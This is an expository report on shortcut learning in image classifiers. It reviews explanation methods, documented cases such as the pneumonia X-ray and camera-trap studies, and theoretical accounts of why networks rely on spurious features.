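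The researchers scored each heatmap on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the planted feature. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. For models that relied on the tag in X-rays of hands, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. But the maps also marked the tag when the model ignored it. In the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for sound models. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

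On X-rays of hands without a tag, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for sound and faulty models, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. An engineer could make little use of this, because she would have no sound model for comparison and would not know from the difference to look for a tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the joints of the hand, they found no significant difference between sound and faulty models.

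They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
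|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation brought the rating of a faulty model below the midpoint, and with a warning, only TCAV did. "Ineffective" is a little too strong for the heatmaps, because participants who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, and participants who saw no explanation did not, but a rating of 3 would still not stop a deployment.

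These results are compatible with the husky study. Snow fills whole regions of an image, and the participants saw pictures that contained it, along with two misclassifications that hinted at its role. A shortcut that an engineer does not suspect may be harder to notice, such as a blur, or may not appear in any image the engineer inspects.

### Tests since 2022

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It compared explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so its result also depends on having a sound model.

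In user studies reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), explanations helped people detect biases, but no heatmap method helped them understand why a model failed on images from categories that looked alike. The suggested reason is that a heatmap shows which region is important but not which property of that region matters.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates a further limit of heatmaps. The experimenters planted a patch in the training images and then made a heatmap for a test image that the model had misclassified. The heatmap could not show the patch because it was not in the test image. They found it only by tracing the prediction back to the training images. The classifier in the husky study similarly misclassified a wolf because the picture had no snow.

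False alarms also remain a problem. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations reflect what stands out in an image more than what is useful for the task. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of skin-cancer classifiers, two common concept-based methods flagged a microscope artefact in a model whose training images contained none. One of them uses the same kind of concept vector as TCAV, which had seemed relatively safe from false alarms in 2022. The method proposed in the study gave such artefacts almost no importance, but it has not yet been shown to work outside its developers' own tests.

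*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a planted shortcut. As a model relies more on the shortcut and less on real concepts, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the importance scores for the real concepts should fall too. But for one concept-based method on the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, the average score rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.84. This method would therefore have made the worst model appear to rely most on real concepts.

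Most evaluations also begin with a shortcut that the experimenters already know about. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) observes that studies of text classifiers tend to use previously reported shortcuts or insert their own, often in extreme form. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps how shortcuts vary from image to image, but starts from known sensitive attributes.

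Searching a whole dataset for shortcuts is more promising than inspecting images one at a time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that groups similar heatmaps and looks for unusual clusters. It has exposed shortcuts in real data, such as photographers' watermarks on pictures of horses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds statistical tests across the dataset, but these require three models to compare. Clustering needs only the suspect model and no prior guess about the shortcut, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a spurious feature or a valid one. This is easy for a watermark on a picture of a horse but much harder for a faint mark on a medical scan.

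## Documented cases in real datasets

The shortcuts in the cases below arose by accident, unlike those that researchers planted in the husky study and in most tests of explanation methods. The people who collected or combined the data overlooked a condition that a classifier could use to predict the label. Most of these cases involve two of the gaps described earlier, an unlisted parameter and missing combinations of that parameter with the classes.

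### Insects, fish and military vehicles

Thomas Dietterich compared the tank story to a flaw in his own insect project, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his account in full. The classifier had to sort insects into 54 classes. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so the bubbles in a picture indicated the insect's class. The classifier was "surprisingly good", but a saliency map, a kind of heatmap, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects.

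The unlisted parameter here is the bubbles or, more broadly, the photographic session. Each session covered one class, so nearly every combination of session and class was missing. Dietterich gives no accuracy figures and mentions no test on new photographs, so the heatmap is the only evidence. His group certainly built classifiers of this type. *Automated Insect Identification through Concatenated Histograms of Local Appearance Features*, by Larios, Deng and colleagues, describes one for stonefly larvae that was meant to make environmental monitoring cheaper. Dietterich concluded that the order of collection should be randomised even when one doesn't know what one is controlling for, and this reasoning is also part of the case for coverage in safety guidance.

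A similar thing happened in a fisheries competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where the task was to identify the kind of fish in a photograph. Gwern summarises Gidi Shperber's 2017 account of the contest. A network pretrained on everyday images solved the problem almost immediately but failed on the validation images used for submissions. The kind of fish had correlated with the boat where the photograph was taken, presumably because different boats catch different species. The boat was another unlisted parameter, and the missing combinations were fish on boats that seldom caught them. Gwern's summary gives no figures for this case either.

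The closest real counterpart to the tank story is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s. The standard task is to tell ten types of target apart. Each image has a bright target in the centre, a dark shadow behind it and "clutter", the reflections from the surrounding ground. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the reflections. The clutter therefore differs between classes, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. In earlier studies, models given only pieces of clutter with no vehicle in them identified the class more often than chance. The usual test images show similar scenes from a slightly different angle, so they contain the same correlation between clutter and class.

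To find out how far models rely on the clutter, Li and colleagues hid parts of the image by replacing them with noise and recorded the model's score for the correct class. They then calculated the Shapley value of each region, a measure from game theory. For the clutter, it is the average gain in score from revealing the clutter, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the three regions. If *v* is the score and *C*, *T* and *S* stand for clutter, target and shadow, this comes to

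φ(*C*) = ⅓[*v*(*C*) − *v*(nothing)] + ⅙[*v*(*C*,*T*) − *v*(*T*)] + ⅙[*v*(*C*,*S*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*C*,*T*,*S*) − *v*(*T*,*S*)]

The eight models tested had accuracies of 93% to 98% on the test images. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest test accuracy (98.2%), although the vehicle itself contributed only 27%. In another model, the vehicle lowered the score for four of the ten classes.

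Models can use the clutter's brightness relative to the target as a clue to the class. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that this ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for every class. The clutter then contributed less to classification, which confirms that the ratio was part of the shortcut. Models with many parameters still relied on the clutter, probably on its texture, which rescaling does not change.

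Li and colleagues call this reliance "overfitting", but it is a shortcut in the sense used here, because it also works on the test images. The study did not test the models on the same vehicles in other terrain, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy they would lose there. A region's share of the score is also not its share of the correct answers, so a model that gets half its score from the clutter might still recognise most vehicles without it. *Unveiling Causalities in SAR ATR* (2023) offers a related explanation, treating imaging conditions as a confounder, a common cause that creates spurious correlations, when radar data are limited.

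### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the pneumonia detector that could recognise a hospital by a metal token. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of the images were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also marked images as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

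The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals did about as well on that hospital's images (0.802 and 0.750). The joint network's higher score on the combined images therefore came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

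A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by their hospital would score 0.861 on the joint test, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If one picks one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The score is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

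Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

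The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which only the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital varied. Each of the five datasets had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
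| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out images from the same hospitals. In Indiana, it scored lower with each of the four unbalanced datasets than with the balanced one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the lowest score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730. The data contain plenty of images from both hospitals, and the gap in coverage comes from the correlation between hospital and diagnosis.

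Collecting data at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid such a correlation. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. A network could tell the two groups apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images. The direction of the X-ray beam can also be a clue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* describes a 2020 experiment in which a classifier trained to ignore beam direction did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

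The first classifiers for COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. X-rays of patients with the disease were scarce in 2020, and many developers combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. If one source has only positive images and the other only negative ones, two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis are empty, as in the husky study, and nothing in the data distinguishes "has COVID-19" from "comes from the first source". In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Joseph Janizek called this worst-case confounding and said it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

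*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models to audit. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the models did worse on new datasets. The researchers traced the shortcuts responsible to differences in how the images were produced that had nothing to do with the disease. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* adds that the results contradict the belief that confounding matters less when the datasets come from similar sources.

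A drop in performance on new data does not by itself show that a classifier learned a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 scored 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. The second collection continued for almost a year longer than the first, and changes in the patients, the virus or the treatment during that time might explain the drop.

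### Camera traps in new places

Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used this to measure how a new background affects a classifier. They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest at random, with 57,868 images in 15 animal classes. They trained a network on images from ten locations and tested it on images from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations.

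| What the classifier received | Error at the training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the animal, cropped by hand | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Only the animal, with a sequence counted as correct if any image in it was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The design excludes several other explanations. All the locations are in one region, so the network did not face unfamiliar species, and the overall mix of animals was similar in the two tests. The cameras fire automatically, so the habits of human photographers did not affect the images. The researchers also alternated training and test days, because splitting the data at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife.

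The background's share of the gap is less certain. Each location had its own mix of species, so the background helped predict the animal during training. Cropping reduced the difference in error from 22 percentage points to 11, as expected if the network had relied on the background. But cropping also removes the need to find a small or half-hidden animal, which may be harder in some places than in others. Even in the cropped images, lighting, camera type and viewing angle differ between locations.

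Location was a known parameter in this case, but ten places covered too little of its range, and the correlation between place and species made the problem worse. Widening the range further also brings in new species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, note that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region because both the places and some of the species are new. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examines recognition over time, a parameter that the 2018 comparison had excluded by using alternating days.

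### Tags on horses and borders around aeroplanes

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a line of text in the corner that credits the photographer or website. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that used this tag to recognise horses. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but took its answers from the questioner's facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

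The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises local patterns in an image statistically before a linear classifier makes the decision. Its accuracy on the test images was excellent. The researchers examined it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through its calculations and divides it among the pixels, producing a heatmap. For some horse pictures, the heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

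A neural network trained on the same pictures barely reacted to the removal of the tag, and its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of their pictures. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes these were mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only with SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering technique mentioned earlier.

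Both features were correlated with the label, but neither was listed as a parameter. The borders are an especially difficult case because they were not in the original photographs. A team could describe every condition in which an aeroplane might be photographed and still miss a clue that its own software adds later.

### What each method of discovery can establish

A test at an outside site measures how well the model works somewhere else, which is what users care about most. It doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature, so it revealed the weakness of the COVID-19 classifiers before anyone knew what they relied on. However, it cannot identify the cause of a fall in performance, because patients, equipment and labelling standards may all differ at the new site. In the pneumonia study, researchers could attribute the fall to the hospital only because they had also varied the rate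 of disease and kept the rest of the sampling the same.

A model can also pass an outside test while relying on the wrong feature, if that feature is present at both sites. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on X-rays from any hospital where most such patients had already been treated, but miss the condition in new emergency patients, who still need the diagnosis.

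Editing the input is better for establishing cause. If the model's answer changes from "car" to "horse" when the only edit is a pasted tag, the tag caused the change. But the researcher has to suspect the tag first, and a result from edited images doesn't show how many errors the model would make in use. Edited images may also look unlike anything in the training data. When Li and colleagues replaced the clutter with noise, for example, a model may have reacted to the noise as well as to the loss of the clutter.

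Heatmaps can reveal features that nobody thought to check, such as the bubbles and the source tag. On their own they are weaker evidence than an edited image, since Adebayo and colleagues found that several heatmap methods mark a feature even when the model ignores it. In the horse study, the researchers used the heatmap to find what to edit, then used the edit to test whether the classifier relied on it. Dietterich's account includes no such edit, although if the classifier did ignore the insects, its results would be hard to explain without the bubbles.

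The radar and pneumonia studies also used a simpler check, which is to predict the label from the suspected feature alone. The radar study used clutter that contained no vehicle, and the pneumonia study ranked cases by hospital. Success shows that the data contain a shortcut and how high a score a model could get by using it, but not whether a given model does use it. The check needs no access to the finished model and is easy enough to run before training, but like editing, it works only for features that somebody has thought of.

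### Rulers and ink beside skin lesions

Unlike the features in the earlier cases, a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion is related to the lesion itself, because dermatologists tend to put one there only if the lesion worries them. According to press coverage, a skin cancer classifier by Esteva and colleagues was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-Pro, on photographs of the same lesions before and after doctors had highlighted them with a purple marker. The ink raised the network's estimate of the probability of cancer.

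*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists both the ink and the ruler only as possible cases of bias. Gwern objects that they carry real information, since they reflect a doctor's concern, and that doctors will keep measuring and marking worrying lesions once the classifier is in use. If the correlation still holds then, the feature is not spurious by this report's definition, and a model that ignored it might be less accurate. The before-and-after photographs prove that the ink influences the network, but not that it makes the network worse in a clinic.

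He proposes a field trial in which several hospitals would use the classifier and follow up every lesion until they knew whether it was malignant. A large drop from the original accuracy would mean that something was wrong, possibly that the classifier relied on the ink. This is the right kind of test, but overall accuracy would not be enough to rule out that problem. Suppose that doctors mark 200 of 1,000 lesions, and that 100 of the marked lesions and 20 of the 800 unmarked ones are malignant. A classifier that looks only for ink would detect 100 of the 120 cancers (83%) and clear 780 of the 880 harmless lesions (89%). It could pass the trial in every hospital where doctors mark lesions in the same way, even though it would only reproduce the doctors' own decisions about which lesions to mark.

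The trial should therefore report accuracy separately for marked and unmarked lesions. The ink-reading classifier would call every marked lesion malignant and every unmarked one harmless, so it could not distinguish cancers from other lesions within either group. A classifier that also examined the lesion still could. Photographing each lesion before anyone marks it would provide a further check. Ink may be an acceptable clue in a clinic that always marks suspicious lesions, but it would be useless, or worse, in an app for people who photograph their own moles, because the classifier would treat the absence of ink as evidence that a mole was harmless.

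### How common such failures are

Gwern accepts that biased data sometimes ruin a classifier but doubts that this is a particularly serious or common problem. He argues that people routinely apply neural networks in new settings with considerable success, and that if the failure were frequent, critics could name many deployed systems it had made useless instead of retelling a story from the 1960s. He adds that developers now usually start from a network trained on a large and varied collection of images, and that they randomly vary the brightness, colour and position of the training pictures, which makes crude clues such as overall brightness harder to exploit.

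The cases partly support him, since standard practice seems to remove some shortcuts and leave others. On the horse pictures, the network with prior training ignored the tag that misled the older model, but it had learned to use the borders around aeroplanes. In the radar study, prior training on ordinary photographs reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%, but it still relied on clutter more than any other model in the comparison.

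The network in the tank story does no better than chance on new photographs. In the real cases that have figures from an outside test, the models got worse but stayed well above chance. The pneumonia network still scored 0.815 in Indiana, and the camera-trap network still named the right animal in 59% of whole images from new locations. Torralba and Efros (2011), whom Gwern cites, found the same when they trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on another. Performance on cars, for example, fell from 57% to 36%. Complete collapse may well be rare, then, while a partial loss of accuracy, which is easier to overlook, is common.

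None of these examples shows how often such failures occur. Researchers choose what to investigate because they suspect a problem, and a striking failure, such as a car classified as a horse, makes a better paper than a classifier that turned out to be sound. Zech and colleagues found significantly worse performance at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons, but all five concern one disease and three sources of data, and the small number of cases in Indiana may have hidden further drops. DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of COVID-19 models, all variations on one design. Auditing so many showed that the result did not depend on an accident of training, but the models count as little more than a single case in an estimate of how common such failures are.

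Selection also keeps some cases out of the record. A shortcut that the held-out test doesn't expose goes unnoticed until someone looks for it, and the source tags were in a public benchmark for years before anyone noticed them. Companies have little reason to publish the shortcuts they find in their own products. Gwern expects the problem to limit itself, because a system's mistakes in use become new training examples that contradict the shortcut. This requires someone to record the right answer, which a fisherman can easily do by looking at the fish, but it can take years to learn that a mole is cancerous.

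There is much less evidence from systems in use than from research datasets. Moleanalyzer-Pro is a commercial product, but the study of it compared photographs and did not follow patients. CLP Magazine reports that several hospitals deployed COVID-Net, one of the faulty COVID-19 models, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. The 2024 and 2026 work on X-rays and camera traps mentioned above also deals with research data. To estimate how common such bias is in practice, researchers would need to list the systems in use, draw a random sample and field-test every system in it, including those that nobody had reason to suspect.

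## Why a learner uses the wrong feature

In the documented cases, the bubbles, the picture borders and the metal token predicted the label, but so did the insect, the aeroplane and the lung. Whether the model comes to use the wrong feature depends partly on the data and partly on the learner, meaning the model and its training algorithm.

### Data that fit two rules equally well

Suppose photographers take every picture of a tank under cloud and every picture of empty forest in sunshine. The rules "tank" and "cloudy" then give the same answer for every photograph. Bayes' rule describes how a dataset *D* should change the odds between them:

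P(tank rule | *D*) / P(cloud rule | *D*) = [P(*D* | tank rule) / P(*D* | cloud rule)] × P(tank rule) / P(cloud rule)

Both rules predict every label correctly, so the fraction in square brackets equals 1, and even a million photographs do not change the odds. Which rule the learner learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

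This problem can arise even when the features don't agree perfectly with the label. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two batches of data and two features, one of which agrees with the label 75% of the time overall and the other 85%. The first feature may be stable while the second agrees with the label in 80% of one batch and 90% of the other, or the second may be stable while the first varies between 80% and 70%. If someone pools the batches without recording which batch each example came from, the two possibilities produce exactly the same data. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data of this kind always allow a second explanation, with different stable features.

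One experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. In the test images, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to train a model to use features that have the same relation to the label in every batch. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) has a similar aim, but the batches are not given, so it infers them using a model trained in the ordinary way.

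| Training method | Received the batches | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to solve the problem in the first version but fails in the second, because its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious happens to be correct only in the first.

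Knowing the batches helps only if they differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a number γ, which is zero if the spurious features behave the same way in every batch. In that case, even unlimited data may not reveal the right feature. In one case they analyse, the number of examples needed per batch is proportional to 1/(number of batches × γ²), so doubling γ cuts that number to a quarter, as does quadrupling the number of batches. The result assumes linear relations and normally distributed features. It also requires every spurious feature to vary between batches, since photographing in different weather does not expose a background that stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also construct datasets that contain enough information to identify the right feature, but from which no efficient algorithm could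 find it if an unproved assumption about a related search problem holds.

### A worked example with light and shape

If the light agrees with the label often but not always, we can calculate which feature the best possible rule would use. Suppose that half the photographs show tanks, and that a model can extract two features from each photograph, the shape and the light. The shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, both in the collected data and in the field. The light agrees with the label in a share *p* of the collected data but only 50% of the time in the field. Given the label, the two features err independently.

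Let *s* be +1 if the shape suggests a tank and −1 if it doesn't, and let *l* be the same for the light. The logarithm of the odds that there is a tank is then

*s* × ln(0.9/0.1) + *l* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The best rule answers "tank" if this sum is positive. When the clues disagree, it follows the one with the larger weight.

| Agreement of light and label in the collected data | Weight of shape | Weight of light | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Accuracy in the field |
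|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, no learner could do better on the held-out photographs. Accuracy in the field drops abruptly from 90% to 50% when *p* passes 90%, because each clue has only two values.

At 80%, the light never changes the rule's answer, but it changes the probability the rule assigns to that answer. When the shape suggests a tank, the probability is 97% if the light also suggests one and 69% if it doesn't. In the field it should be 90% in both cases. The difference would matter to a user who acted only on answers with a probability above, say, 75%.

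Several weak spurious features can also override the shape together, even if none could alone. Suppose a second one, such as the colour of the foliage, also agrees with the label 80% of the time in the collected data and 50% in the field, independently of the other clues. The two have a combined weight of 2.77, so they override the shape whenever both contradict it. Accuracy rises to 92.8% on held-out photographs but falls to 70% in the field.

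### Simplicity bias

As the reliability of the shape approaches 100%, its weight in this calculation grows without limit, so the best rule ignores the light unless the light is perfectly reliable too. Real networks don't always learn this rule. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones. For example, a network that has to tell swans from bears might learn to use colour and then get polar bears wrong.

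Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature has a single cut-off, and four if the classes alternate along it in five intervals. In one artificial dataset, every example had one simple feature and 49 five-interval features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly.

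Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values between examples to find out which features a trained network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others together had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so with 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent. On images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck, four standard image networks likewise used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

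In a further test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex features were always right. The networks still used the simple feature alone and got about 95% of the test examples right. Adjusting the training settings did not change this. So simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a rule that is less accurate than the alternative even on held-out examples, which the arithmetic of light and shape can't explain.

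Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, using a simple feature and one with three intervals. But the evidence comes mostly from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", which they try to supply for one-hidden-layer networks. As Shah and colleagues say, it is only a hypothesis that the spurious features in real data are the simple ones. This is plausible for snow or overall brightness, but less obviously true of the differences between X-ray scanners.

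*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature: predictivity, or how well it indicates the label, and availability, or roughly how easily a network picks it up. A network can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one, and image networks used in practice rely on features other than the object more than the statistics of the data justify. But the two properties may be hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label.

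### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity bias can't explain every failure. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for failures in tasks that should be easy. They required the true feature to predict the label perfectly and to have the same distribution everywhere. They required the spurious feature to take only two values in training, to be independent of the true feature within each class, and to be a separate input to the model. They studied linear classifiers, for which the true feature is as simple as the spurious one.

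In the easiest such task, each feature is a single number, +1 or −1. A max-margin classifier, which draws the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, does not use the light in this task, however strong the correlation, as long as there are some exceptions, such as tanks in sunshine. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two mechanisms that explain why this result does not hold in more realistic cases.

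They call the first a geometric skew. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For images of digits, the weights this requires on the true feature grow with the number of images, perhaps because a larger collection contains more images that are hard to classify. If exceptions are rare, small weights on the true feature are enough to classify them, and a weight on the light can classify the rest. This combination requires smaller weights overall than classifying every image by shape.

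Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed for all the examples. With light coded as +1 or −1, its weight *w* satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the light then changes the score by at least 1.6, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into −0.6. As exceptions become nearly as common as other examples, *r* approaches 1 and the weight approaches zero. The proof assumes that the weights grow. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in two image collections but did not explain it.

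The other mechanism, a statistical skew, affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, even where a max-margin classifier would ignore the light. At the start, every example influences the weights about equally. A share *p* of them pushes the weight of the light up and the rest push it down, so the net push is proportional to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.95 this is 0.9, almost as much as the push of 1 towards the shape. Later steps correct the mistake, but they shrink as the errors do. After training time *t*, the influence of the light relative to the shape is at most of the order of

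ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / ln *t*

The numerator is the weight of the light in the worked example. The denominator grows so slowly that increasing the training time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units only halves the bound.

To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced dataset and then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. Copies don't change the geometry, so any difference had to come from the statistical skew. The networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature, both for digits and photographs with a coloured line added.

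*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition. In its two-feature model, a linear classifier favours the spurious feature if that feature's strength in the input, multiplied by 2*p* − 1, exceeds the true feature's strength. At *p* = 0.95, the spurious feature would have to be only about 11% stronger. This is worrying for photographs, where a change of light affects every pixel and a half-hidden tank affects only a few.

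For linear classifiers on the class of easy tasks, the two skews are both necessary and sufficient for failure. Nagarajan and colleagues don't extend that claim to deep networks. They also describe a failure without any visible correlation. They tinted most of a collection of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. A network's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more when all the test images were green. They trace this to a less visible correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels, which would not have been revealed by checking that each tint was equally common for cats and dogs.

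### How rare exceptions slow learning

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse theoretically how a two-layer network learns from inputs that are lists of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts the label on its own. The third value is a spurious feature that agrees with the label except in a small share λ of examples.

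The weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially from almost the start of training. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so those examples contribute little to further updates. The exceptions still produce large errors but are too rare to compensate, so the network barely learns the true rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network would have had enough data to learn the true rule without the spurious feature present.

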